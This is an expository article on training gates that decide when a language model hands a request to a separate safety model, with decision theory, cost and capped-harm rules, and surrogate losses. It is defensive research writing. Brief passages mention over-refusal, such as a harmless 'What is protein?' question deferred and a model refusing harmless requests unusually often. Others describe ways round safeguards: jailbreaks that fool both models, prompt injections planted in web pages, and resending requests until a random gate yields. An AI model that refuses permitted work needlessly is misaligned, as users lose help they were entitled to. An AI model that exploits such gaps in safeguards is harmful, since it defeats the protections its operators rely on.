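# Learning when a language model should defer generation to a safety model

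## What it means to defer an answer to a safety model

A company that runs a language model can let a second model answer some requests. The *primary model* answers by default. The *safety model* is a separate language model that the company expects to handle certain requests more safely. The *gate*, a written rule or trained classifier, decides which of the two answers. Machine-learning researchers call the hand-over *deferral*, an idea they developed for classifiers that pass some cases to an *expert*, often a human such as a doctor. Here the safety model takes the expert's role, and it can also be wrong.

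In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the primary model in this example. Automated safety checks run on every request to it, and *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists biology among the areas they cover. Anthropic had tuned the checks primarily for robustness, so they also caught harmless technical work. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, an article in Understanding AI, describes a test with the question "What is protein?" The question set off a check, presumably the one for biology, and the system passed the message to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the answer. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question itself.

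Fable 5 could have answered safely, so this was an *unneeded deferral*, a false positive of the gate. A gate can also fail by leaving a dangerous request with the primary model. A third failure, which is easier to overlook, is sending a request to a safety model that handles it worse than the primary model would have.

### Refusals, cheap models and guard models

Deferral differs from refusal in that a model still writes a reply to the request. The two are easy to confuse because Anthropic's API reports the same stop reason for a block by a safety classifier and a refusal by the model itself, as Bricken and colleagues point out. Not every block leads to a deferral. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that some cybersecurity requests go to an older model, while attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning get no answer from any model. A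 deferral can also end in a refusal if the safety model declines the request.

Cost-saving routing resembles deferral to a safety model in that a classifier chooses between two models for each request, but its purpose is to save money. *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs* (Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues, 2024) describes query routing as a trade-off between fast, weak models and slower, more accurate ones. It distinguishes routing from a cascade, which passes a request through a series of models, moving on only when the current model's confidence is low. Neither design accounts for harm. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) tested cost-saving routers that chose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B, using AdvBench, a collection of harmful prompts. The routers sent most of the prompts to the weaker model, and attacks succeeded more often as a result. A router built to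 detect difficulty probably rates many harmful requests as easy, and so doesn't send them to the better-defended model.

A *guard model* reads a prompt, or a prompt with its answer, and returns a verdict on whether the text is harmful. It writes nothing for the user. A gate may contain a guard model, but in much of the published safety work on routing and delegation, the choice is between two guard models, so the system defers a verdict and never the writing of an answer. In *SafeRoute* (2025), a router picks between a small guard model and a large one, and its training labels mark the large one as the right choice only where it is correct and the small one is wrong. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) pairs a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the monitored language model, with a larger language model as the expert. The probe and the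 expert both return a score for the same input.

Results of this kind apply only partly to deferred answers. In both cases, the choice depends on whether the second model will do better on the input. But a verdict can be checked against a known correct value, so a researcher can count each model's mistakes directly. Answers are harder to score because they can be harmful or useless by degrees, someone has to grade them, and the same model may write a different one on the next attempt. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) studies a set-up closer to the protein example. Its router scores each model in a pool for the request and lets the model with the lowest score write the answer. The paper records separately whether each model's output was harmful and whether it completed the user's task, so a safe but useless answer does not count as a full success.

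### From rejection to deferral

The theory began with classifiers that could decline to classify. C. K. Chow wrote on the problem in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rejection rule and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. A classifier with this *reject option* incurs a fixed penalty $c$ for each case it rejects, and should predict only when it is at least $1-c$ confident. This framework does not cover what happens to rejected cases.

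In most real settings, something happens to an input after the model rejects it. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that can pass cases to a decision-maker whom the designers do not control, and calls the problem of training it *learning to defer*. Its example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented form. Under the reject option, the model should decline those cases. But if the doctor who receives them is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain guess. The paper proves that the reject option is the special case of learning to defer in which the decision-maker's loss is the same on every input.

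Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the problem the form that much later work uses. A classifier $h$ makes predictions, an expert supplies a prediction $m$, and a rejector $r$ chooses between them. The system tries to minimise

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]+\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

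Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the correct label. The first term is the classifier's loss, which counts when the rejector keeps the case ($r=0$). The second is the expert's loss, which counts when the rejector passes the case to the expert ($r=1$). Setting $\ell_{\text{exp}}$ to a constant $c$ reduces this to the reject option. For language models, $h$ becomes the primary model, $r$ the gate and $m$ the safety model's answer, although something else must then replace the correct label. Mozannar and Sontag also introduced the first training loss that works for more than two classes and provably gives the best classifier and rejector at its minimum.

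Their method trains the classifier and rejector together. An operator of language models usually has both models already and trains only the gate, which is called *two-stage deferral*. Many gates are instead *heuristic gates*, which act on a harm score, an uncertainty score or a written rule and are not trained on the difference between the two models' results. The check that caught the protein question appears to be one of these. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a classifier trained on rules about which content to allow, with no comparison of the two models' answers.

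The quantity that a heuristic gate leaves out is the *delegation value*, meaning how much better the expert's result is than the primary's on a given input. For verdicts, Pona and colleagues define it as

$$v(x,y)=P_{\epsilon}(y\mid x)-P_{\rho}(y\mid x),$$

the probability that the expert $\epsilon$ gives to the correct label minus the probability that the probe $\rho$ gives to it. One of their test inputs was a wrist scan report that the dataset labels as low-stakes. The probe put the chance of high stakes at about 5%, the expert at nearly 100%, so the delegation value was about −0.95. Calling the expert turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

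### More careful or less capable

Safety models come in two kinds. One kind is more careful than the primary model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would go to a reasoning model, which spends longer on the context before answering and, in OpenAI's tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently. In *SafeThinker*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) made a careful model by fine-tuning a copy of the primary one. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful response and a refusal, and trained the copy to refuse even after the first words of the harmful response. They also trained it on ordinary answers from the original model to preserve its general ability.

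The other kind of safety model is safer because it is less capable. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, the request now goes to Claude Opus 5, which, according to Anthropic, lacks Fable's level of biological capability and so cannot help a malicious user as much. This works only for harms that take skill, such as developing a biological weapon, and not for harms like written abuse, which a weaker model can also produce. A weaker model can also be more willing to help an attacker, even if its help is less useful, which is consistent with the AdvBench result, where Mistral-7B was both the less capable model and the easier one to attack.

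The two kinds of safety model also affect ordinary users differently. On a harmless question, a less capable model can at best match the primary one, so the delegation value is zero or negative. With a careful model of equal ability, the user might lose little more than time. Real safety models often mix the two. Anthropic says its fallback model has strong safeguards of its own and expects it to give helpful answers to most legitimate requests that the gate sends it. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, used a safety-tuned model of 1.1 billion parameters to steer one of 13 billion, and found that giving the small model more influence made answers to mathematics problems much worse.

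Training a gate requires a way to measure which answer is safer, and that measure depends on the kind of safety model. A grader can check a careful model's answer against a guideline, but for a less capable model the grader would have to estimate how far the answer advances a dangerous project, which is much harder to label.

### When the gate can act

The earliest a system can defer is before the primary model has written anything. At that point, the gate can check the request and sometimes other material. Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so a document can trigger a deferral even when the user's own words would not. Fang and colleagues also use the primary model's internal state. Their gate is a small classifier on the model's last hidden layer that outputs the probability that the request is harmful and the probability that it is safe.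 If the two differ by no more than a set margin, the system treats the request as uncertain. It refuses confidently harmful requests with a fixed apology and sends confidently safe ones to the fine-tuned copy, in case a disguised attack has fooled the classifier.

A gate at this point has to predict both models' answers, and it has no information about anything that arrives later. The missing information matters for AI agents, which call tools and read the results, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or an email. Bhatti and Vaddina calculated that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, even a perfect router would lower the harm rate by at most two percentage points if it chose a model before the attack arrived. The figure is small partly because the benchmark is nearly saturated, so there was little harm left to remove.

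A gate can also act while the model is still answering. It can then take the partial answer into account, but the user may already have read that text. Bricken and colleagues report that if one of Anthropic's classifiers stops Fable 5 in mid-answer and the developer has switched on automatic fallback, the partial text stays and the safety model continues from it. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) formally studies a related design called one-time deferral. For an output of at most $L$ tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one by one), the gate picks a position from 1 to $L+1$ from which the expert takes over. Position 1 hands over the whole output, and position $L+1$ hands over none of it. This gate picks the position from the input alone, whereas Anthropic's classifiers can react to what the model has written.

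If the gate waits for a finished draft, it has the whole prompt and the whole answer, the same pair that the guard models in *SafeRoute* judge. It then only has to predict whether the safety model would do better, because it already has the primary model's answer. But this delays the response, since the user cannot watch the answer appear and may wait for a draft that the system discards.

The gate can also act at every token. In the token-level version by Rayan and Tewari, the gate at step $j$ receives the input and all tokens so far, from both the primary model and the expert, and chooses which model supplies the next one. For uncertain requests, Fang and colleagues compare the two models' probabilities for the next token. If these differ too much, the safety model picks the token; otherwise the system draws it from a weighted average. Wang and colleagues blend the two models throughout.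 Their small safety model proposes tokens, and the share that the combined system accepts is used as a sign of risk. When that share is low, the system widens its choice from tokens that both models rank highly to tokens that either ranks highly. This is deferral only in a loose sense, because neither model writes the answer alone. Comparing the two models token by token gives the gate direct information about what the safety model would write next, which is missing when the gate acts earlier, but it requires both models to run side by side and share a vocabulary.

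The hand-over lasts longer in some products than in others. At OpenAI it is temporary and applies to single messages, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). In Anthropic's apps, the second model answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back.

### Four kinds of evidence

Theorems can show which gate would be best if the true probabilities were known, and whether training with a given loss leads to that gate as the amount of data grows without limit. They are less informative about a gate trained on a few thousand examples. Rayan and Tewari prove a bound for finite data, but it includes a term for how well the chosen class of gates can fit the problem, and that term does not shrink with more data.

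Statistical guarantees from held-out data apply to one particular gate. Pona and colleagues use held-out inputs to choose the threshold at which their system calls the expert. In their experiments, this keeps the share of expert calls within a set budget with at least 90% confidence. The guarantee holds even if the gate performs poorly, but it requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and attackers have a strong incentive to violate that condition.

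Controlled experiments put the same requests to both models, so researchers can compare the answer a user would have received with the one the gate withheld. They can also deliberately use a bad safety model. The results depend heavily on the baseline. Bhatti and Vaddina compared one router with the best single model in its pool, choosing that model in two ways. The router never beat the model chosen with hindsight from the test data when they tested on categories of request absent from training. When they chose the model from training data, as an operator would have to, the median difference was zero.

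Observing products shows what companies actually run under real traffic. But an outsider gets only one answer per request and can't see what the other model would have written, and only the company has the logs. The protein question shows that Fable 5's gate made an unneeded deferral on one Wednesday in June 2026, but we can't tell from it how many others the gate made that day.

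## Theory: which requests should be deferred

The reject option is the easiest case to work out, because there is only one model and every rejection costs the same. Suppose that a classifier has the true probability $P(y\mid x)$ of each label $y$ for an input $x$. If it predicts, its best choice is the most probable label, and it is then wrong with probability $1-\max_y P(y\mid x)$. If it rejects, it pays the fixed cost $c$. The total loss is an average over inputs, and the choice on one input doesn't change the loss on any other. The classifier therefore minimises the total by taking the cheaper option each time, which means rejecting when

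$$1-\max_y P(y\mid x)>c.$$

This is *Chow's rule*. Chow had derived it by 1957, along with a version that limits how often the classifier may reject, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019).

With two classes and $c=0.2$, the classifier predicts "positive" if the probability of that class is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities. Estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because an error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across a threshold.

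Counting errors treats all mistakes as equally bad. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any loss. The classifier finds the prediction with the lowest expected loss and rejects if that loss exceeds $c$. A medical classifier can then treat a missed tumour as far worse than a false alarm.

### When the second model can also be wrong

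In deferral, the expert's expected loss on the same input replaces the fixed cost. The argument is otherwise the same. If the gate keeps the input, the chance of error is that of the classifier's prediction $h(x)$. If it defers, the chance of error is that of the expert's prediction $m$, and the system may also pay a fee $c$ for using the expert. Taking the cheaper option on each input means deferring when

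$$P(m=y\mid x)-P(h(x)=y\mid x)>c.$$

Mozannar and Sontag proved a version of this condition without the fee, in which the classifier can also vary. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved it for two fixed models with the fee, which is the two-stage setting. If the expert is always right, the condition reduces to Chow's rule.

The gate should leave an input with an unsure classifier if the expert would do even worse on it, as in the melanoma example. It should sometimes defer even when the classifier is confident. For example, if the classifier is right 90% of the time on some kind of input and the expert is right 99% of the time, the gate should defer whenever the penalty for deferring is below 0.09.

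Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that a wrong choice increases the expected loss by exactly the gap between the two options on that input. With no fee for deferring, picking the worse of two models that are right 70% and 69% of the time lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while picking the worse of two that are right 95% and 20% of the time lowers it by 75. A gate can therefore choose wrongly on many inputs and still be nearly optimal, provided that the two options are almost equally good on those inputs, so the share of correct choices is a poor measure of a gate.

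The difference in accuracy also equals the chance that only the expert is right minus the chance that only the classifier is right. Some work on cascades leaves out the second term. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) trains its deferral model to estimate the probability that the small model is wrong and the large one right. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) uses the same training label for tasks with a correct answer. The omission matters little if the larger model is almost never worse. But if, for some kind of input, there is a 10% chance that only the expert is right and a 20% chance that only the classifier is, a gate trained on these labels would estimate a 10% chance of gain and might defer, although deferring lowers accuracy by ten percentage points. Jitkrittum and colleagues avoid this by assigning a label of −1 to inputs on which only the classifier is right.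 Pona and colleagues, whose delegation value can also be negative, call the share of inputs with a positive value the *effective delegation capacity*. Deferring a larger share than this means deferring some inputs on which the expert does no better.

For translation, *Language Model Cascades* trains the gate on the difference between the two models' scores on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. This gives the gate a graded training signal instead of a right-or-wrong label, which is closer to what a safety gate requires.

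### A price for harm

The derivation works without a correct label, provided that each option has an expected cost, the gate picks exactly one option, and costs add up across requests. In *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024) prove that for any bounded costs and any number of experts, the best gate picks the agent with the lowest expected cost. For object detection, where a system must name and locate an object, their cost is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, plus a consultation penalty for each expert. A safety gate can use the same sum with harm and unhelpfulness as the two kinds of error.

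For a request $x$, let $H_P(x)$ and $U_P(x)$ be the probabilities that the primary model's answer is harmful and that it is unhelpful, and let $H_S(x)$ and $U_S(x)$ be the same for the safety model. An unhelpful answer costs 1 and a harmful one costs $w$. The expected costs are

$$C_P(x)=w\,H_P(x)+U_P(x),\qquad C_S(x)=w\,H_S(x)+U_S(x),$$

and the gate should defer when $C_S(x)<C_P(x)$, which is the same as

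$$w\,[H_P(x)-H_S(x)]>U_S(x)-U_P(x).$$

The left side is the value of the harm avoided, and the right side is the helpfulness lost.

Take $w=50$ and three invented requests: a question about medication doses, a question about cleaning chemicals, and a disguised request that fools both models equally often. On all three, the primary model is unhelpful with probability 0.05 and the more cautious safety model with probability 0.5.

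| Request | Primary model's harm risk | Safety model's harm risk | Primary model's cost | Safety model's cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 0.02 | 0.004 | 1.05 | 0.70 | Defer |
| Cleaning | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.55 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Disguised | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.05 | 1.50 | Keep |

A heuristic gate that defers whenever the primary model's harm risk passes 0.013 handles the medication and cleaning questions correctly but gets the disguised request wrong, with a loss of 0.45 each time. No threshold on the primary model's risk can get both the medication question and the disguised request right, because that risk is 0.02 for both. With these numbers, the correct threshold is the safety model's harm risk plus 0.009, so it varies with a risk that the heuristic gate doesn't measure.

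An operator does not need a precise value of $w$ to decide these three cases. Deferring the medication question is worthwhile when $w$ is above about 28, and deferring the cleaning question when $w$ is above 75. Deferring the disguised request is never worthwhile, because it avoids no harm. An operator who is sure only that a harmful answer is between 30 and 70 times as bad as an unhelpful one can therefore decide to defer only the medication question.

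The decision to defer should depend on the size of the reduction in harm, not the ratio between the two risks. On the medication question, the safety model is one-fifth as likely to do harm. If the two risks were 0.001 and 0.0002, the ratio would be the same, but deferring would avoid harm worth only 0.04 and lose 0.45 in helpfulness.

Leaving out unhelpfulness amounts to giving harm infinite weight relative to it. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of 44 models refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. An evaluation that scored only harm would have ranked that model first.

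The rule's four probabilities depend on the information available to the gate, so a gate that reads only the request may have to average over safe and unsafe continuations. The rule also assumes that costs add up across requests, but this assumption can fail. If the safety model handles the rest of the conversation after a switch, as in Anthropic's apps, the gate should compare the expected costs over the whole remaining conversation. A single suspicious message is then a weaker reason to defer when the user has an hour of harmless work ahead.

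### A cap in place of a price

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes an accounting scheme for deployed language models that separates failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, from those that can only be ranked by severity, such as a serious clinical error. Adding a severity score to a sum of money would give a number in no meaningful unit, so the scheme leaves severe failures out of the cost and caps the probability of each one instead. The cap applies even when exceeding it would save money.

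For a gate, the capped problem is to minimise unhelpfulness while keeping the average rate of harm at or below a limit $\tau$:

$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}[U_r(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[H_r(x)]\le\tau.$$

Here $U_r(x)$ and $H_r(x)$ are the probabilities for whichever model the gate $r$ picks. The standard method is to introduce a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}[U_r(x)+\lambda H_r(x)]-\lambda\tau.$$

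The last term doesn't depend on the gate. What remains is a sum of costs over requests, so the earlier argument applies, and the gate should defer when

$$\lambda\,[H_P(x)-H_S(x)]>U_S(x)-U_P(x).$$

This is the same rule with $\lambda$ where the price $w$ stood. The operator chooses the cap, and the cap determines the price.

Raising $\lambda$ never increases average harm. An operator can therefore find the right value by bisection, raising $\lambda$ when harm is above the cap and lowering it otherwise. If harm is already below the cap at $\lambda=0$, the cap has no effect.

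*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied this method to language-model training. It trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then combined the scores using a multiplier that was adjusted during training. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) leave the language model fixed and use the multiplier to choose among its candidate answers. They call the multiplier a "shadow price for harmfulness", show that expected harm never rises as the multiplier increases, and find its value by binary search on a small set of prompts.

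*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) solves the capped problem for deferral itself. Its main theorem extends the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, to any finite set of options and any number of constraints. Each constraint gets its own multiplier, and the best policy picks the option with the highest score after subtracting the constraint terms, weighted by their multipliers. The search for the multiplier is as simple as the one above when there is only one constraint, but with several the algorithm must search over combinations of multipliers, a practical drawback for an operator that caps each kind of severe harm separately.

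A multiplier may not determine the gate completely. Suppose the three invented requests each make up a third of the traffic and the cap is 1%. With no deferral, the harm rate is about 1.67%. Deferring every medication question brings it to 1.13%, and deferring every cleaning question as well brings it to 0.93%. The least unhelpful way to reach exactly 1% is to defer all of the medication questions and two thirds of the cleaning questions. The multiplier is then 75. At that value, unhelpfulness plus 75 times harm is the same for both models on a cleaning question, so the multiplier doesn't determine how many of these to defer. Charusaie and Samadi break such ties at random, with a probability calculated to meet the constraint exactly. They also prove that when the share of deferrals is capped, finding the best policy without randomness is NP-hard in general.

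Randomness would rarely be necessary in practice. Franc and colleagues find that the cost-based and capped versions of the reject option all lead to the same structure, one threshold with a random choice at the boundary. They note that boundary cases usually have zero probability when inputs vary continuously. Avoiding randomness makes a safety gate more secure, because an attacker could resend a request until a random gate passed it to the primary model.

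A cap on average harm does not limit the harm from each kind of request. In the example, the harm rate for disguised requests stays at 2%, twice the cap, and the gate compensates by deferring cleaning questions that it would have kept under a fixed harm penalty of 50. If disguised requests rose to half of the traffic, with the rest split equally between the other two kinds, the lowest achievable harm rate would be 1.2%, and no gate could meet the cap with this safety model. Under a fixed penalty, the decision on each request would stay the same while average harm rose. Operators who cap harm should therefore expect ordinary users to lose some helpfulness when attacks increase. Despite what Abbas and colleagues say about not trading severe harms, a cap that affects the gate's decisions implies a rate of exchange between harm and helpfulness, even though the operator doesn't have to state it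 in advance.

### When a threshold on one score is enough

Many gates use only information from the primary model, and this is sometimes enough. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the case in which the score is the primary model's true chance of being right. If ranking inputs by this score gives the same order as ranking them by the primary model's chance of being right minus the second model's, a threshold on the score gives the best achievable accuracy at every deferral rate.

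The rankings agree if the second model is equally likely to be wrong on every input (for example, if it is never wrong), because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. Similarly, a threshold on the primary model's harm risk is optimal if the safety model's expected loss and the primary model's unhelpfulness don't vary between requests.

A system that answers every flagged request with a fixed refusal comes close to this. If a refusal has a loss of 1 for every request, the problem reduces to Chow's, and with $w=50$ and $U_P=0.05$ the system should refuse when the primary model's harm risk exceeds 0.019. This may explain why thresholds on harm scores seem natural in safety work, where the choice for years was between answering and refusing. They are less suitable when a second model writes a real answer, because the quality of that answer varies by request.

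The condition fails when the second model is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained one image classifier on all ImageNet classes and a larger one on the dog images plus a varying share of the others. When the larger classifier was trained on all the non-dog images too, comparing both models' confidence worked little better than deferring whenever the first model's confidence fell below a threshold. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the comparison worked much better because it deferred dog images to the specialist and left the rest to the first model. The threshold also deferred non-dog images on which the first model had low confidence, and the specialist was even less accurate on those.

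A confidence threshold also fails where both models perform poorly. The researchers assigned random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes out of 100, so that neither model could do better than chance on them. The first model had low confidence on these images, so the threshold used many of its allowed deferrals on them without improving accuracy. A jailbreak that works on both the primary and the safety model creates the same problem, because the risk is high but deferring has no benefit.

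A third failure occurred when class frequencies differed between training and test data. Some classes had 500 training images and others only 50, while the test set contained all classes equally. The larger second model performed better on the rare classes, but a threshold on the first model's confidence did not account for this.

In all three settings, a small neural network trained to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's outputs did better than the threshold, without having to run the second model to make its decision. But if the first model's outputs carry no information about where the second model fails, the network's best prediction of the second model's performance is a constant, and its rule reduces to a confidence threshold. The network can also overfit. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one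 of the learned rules did well on its training data but failed to generalise, even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

These experiments used image classifiers and counted errors, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about language models. But the failures follow from the ranking condition and would arise with any cost. Correcting them requires data on both models. Charusaie and Samadi prove that reducing each example to a single "defer" or "keep" label can discard information needed for the best gate. Another reason to store both models' harm and helpfulness scores is that the correct label can change with $w$. Training on costs based on these scores also requires a surrogate loss, and *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) provides losses that allow a general cost for each deferral.

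### A less capable safety model

Sending biology questions from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 5 makes sense because an accurate answer is harmful when the user is malicious. If accuracy were the only measure, this would be a mistake, since a gate should never defer to a model that is less accurate on every request.

The cost rule can express this by separating two kinds of user. Let $q$ be the probability, given the request, that the user is malicious. Let $A_P$ and $A_S$ be the chances that the primary and safety models would give such a user real help, and $B_P$ and $B_S$ the chances that they would give a legitimate user a helpful answer. If failing a malicious user costs nothing, the gate should defer when

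$$w\,q\,(A_P-A_S)>(1-q)\,(B_P-B_S).$$

Suppose 1% of the users who send a certain request are malicious. The primary model would help a malicious user with probability 0.8 and a legitimate user with probability 0.95. For the safety model, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.85. At $w=50$, the expected loss is about 0.45 for the primary model and 0.20 for the safety model. Deferring therefore more than halves the expected loss, even though the safety model is less likely to help either kind of user.

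For the question "What is protein?", both $A_P$ and $A_S$ are practically zero, since no answer to it would advance a weapon. The left side of the inequality is therefore practically zero whatever $q$ is, so there is no reason to defer. A classifier that only detects that the subject is biology can't separate this question from one whose answer could advance a weapon.

Refusing, the other option, gives a loss of 0.99 in the example because 99 in 100 users are legitimate and get no help. The weaker model does much better here only because it lacks most of the primary model's dangerous ability but keeps most of its everyday ability. If it were instead half as likely as the primary model to help any user, legitimate or malicious, refusing would be better than deferring whenever deferring was better than keeping the request. The case for a weaker safety model therefore depends on its losing more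 dangerous ability than everyday ability, but a benchmark of ordinary biology questions measures only the loss of everyday ability.

The weapon example also casts doubt on the assumption that the total loss is the sum of the losses on individual requests. A dangerous project can take hundreds of questions. The answer to each may carry too little risk to justify deferral, so a gate that evaluates requests one at a time might not defer any of them, even if the answers together would be a serious help.

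## Theory: training losses that recover the best gate

The best gate picks the model with the lower expected cost on each request, but an operator's data contain no expected costs. They consist of records, each holding a request, one answer from each model and a cost for each answer. Let the primary model's answer cost $c_0$ and the safety model's answer cost $c_1$. Suppose that the gate computes a score $r(x)$ from the request and defers when the score is positive. Its loss on the record is then

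$$c_0\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)\le 0]+c_1\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)>0].$$

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, can't minimise the average of this loss over all records. It adjusts each parameter in whichever direction lowers the loss, but the loss on a record is $c_0$ for every score below zero and $c_1$ for every score above it, so a small change in the score usually has no effect. For example, raising a score from −3 to −0.1 brings the gate much closer to deferring but doesn't change the loss.

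Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, studied training a linear classifier and a linear rejector together, each splitting the inputs along one flat boundary. They proved that even if some linear pair makes no mistakes, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate below 50% by any fixed margin, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists doubt. Without deferral, linear programming quickly finds an error-free linear classifier whenever one exists. The difficulty comes from combining the classifier with the rejector. If the expert always answers "no", the system answers "yes" only when the classifier answers "yes" and the rejector doesn't defer, so training means finding the overlap of two half-spaces, a problem already known to be hard.

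The same researchers wrote the exact minimisation as an integer program with two yes-or-no variables per training example. On 1,000 synthetic examples where the lowest possible error was 7.5%, the program reached 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method. Solving it takes too long on large datasets.

Most methods therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the true one. This helps only if a low surrogate loss leads to a low deferral loss. Let $\mathcal{E}_S(r)$ be the expected surrogate loss of a gate and $\mathcal{E}_D(r)$ its expected deferral loss, and let a star mark the lowest value that any function can reach. A surrogate is *Bayes-consistent* if, for every sequence of gates $r_1, r_2, \dots$,

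$$\mathcal{E}_S(r_n)\to\mathcal{E}_S^*\quad\text{implies}\quad\mathcal{E}_D(r_n)\to\mathcal{E}_D^*.$$

The definition allows all functions, including ones that no network of practical size could represent.

### Two fixed models

For two-stage deferral, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give a surrogate that replaces the jump with two logistic curves:

$$\ell(r)=c_0\log(1+e^{-r})+c_1\log(1+e^{r}).$$

The first term shrinks as the score rises, so a record on which the primary model did badly pushes the score up, towards deferral. The second term grows with the score, so a record on which the safety model did badly pushes the score down.

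To find the minimum, fix a request $x$ and average over everything that can vary given that request, such as the models' random choice of words. With $C_0=\mathbb{E}[c_0\mid x]$ and $C_1=\mathbb{E}[c_1\mid x]$, the expected surrogate loss is $C_0\log(1+e^{-r})+C_1\log(1+e^{r})$. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is

$$-\frac{C_0}{1+e^{r}}+\frac{C_1e^{r}}{1+e^{r}}.$$

This is zero when $C_1e^{r}=C_0$, which gives

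$$r^*(x)=\log\frac{\mathbb{E}[c_0\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[c_1\mid x]}.$$

If both expected costs are positive, the derivative increases with $r$, so there is no other minimum. The logarithm is positive exactly when the primary model has the higher expected cost, so a gate with this score follows the optimal rule.

The medication question in the earlier example had expected costs of 1.05 for the primary model and 0.70 for the safety model, so its best score is $\log(1.05/0.70)\approx 0.41$ and the gate defers. The score is about −0.24 for the cleaning question and about −0.36 for the disguised request, so the gate keeps both with the primary model. The operator doesn't have to estimate these expected costs. A single record of the medication question might show a cost of 50 or zero for the primary model, but with enough records, minimising the average loss brings the score to the right value.

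In the supplementary material for *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) had already proved the same result for a wider family of smooth losses. They also showed that in classification, with the primary model unchanged, the system falls short of the best possible pair of primary model and gate by at most the primary model's shortfall in accuracy plus a second term. That term shrinks to zero as the gate approaches its minimum surrogate loss.

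Mao and colleagues consider their two-stage loss particularly suitable for language models because it leaves the models and their training unchanged, but their experiments used image classifiers. Three experts covered the first 30%, the next 30% and the last 40% of the classes. The new loss beat an earlier consistent one by 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on four datasets. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 67.99% to 68.70%.

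With three or more experts and costs that count errors, their guarantees assume that at most one expert is right on any input. The experiment was designed to meet this assumption, but language models rarely would, since several of them can answer an ordinary request well. The assumption isn't needed when there are only two models. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) proves consistency for a router over any number of fixed experts with bounded costs, which could cover an operator with several safety models.

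### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the rejector together by treating "defer" as one more class. For $K$ labels, a network produces $K+1$ scores: $g_1,\dots,g_K$ for the labels and $g_\perp$ for deferral. A softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

The system predicts the label with the highest score, unless the deferral score is at least as high. On an example with correct label $y$ and expert prediction $m$, the loss is

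$$L_{\text{CE}}=-\log p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\log p_\perp.$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the share of the correct label grows. The second applies only when the expert is right, and it falls as the share of "defer" grows.

The minimum again follows from fixing $x$. Let $\eta_i$ be the true probability of label $i$ and $a$ the probability that the expert is right. The expected loss is

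$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i\log p_i-a\log p_\perp,$$

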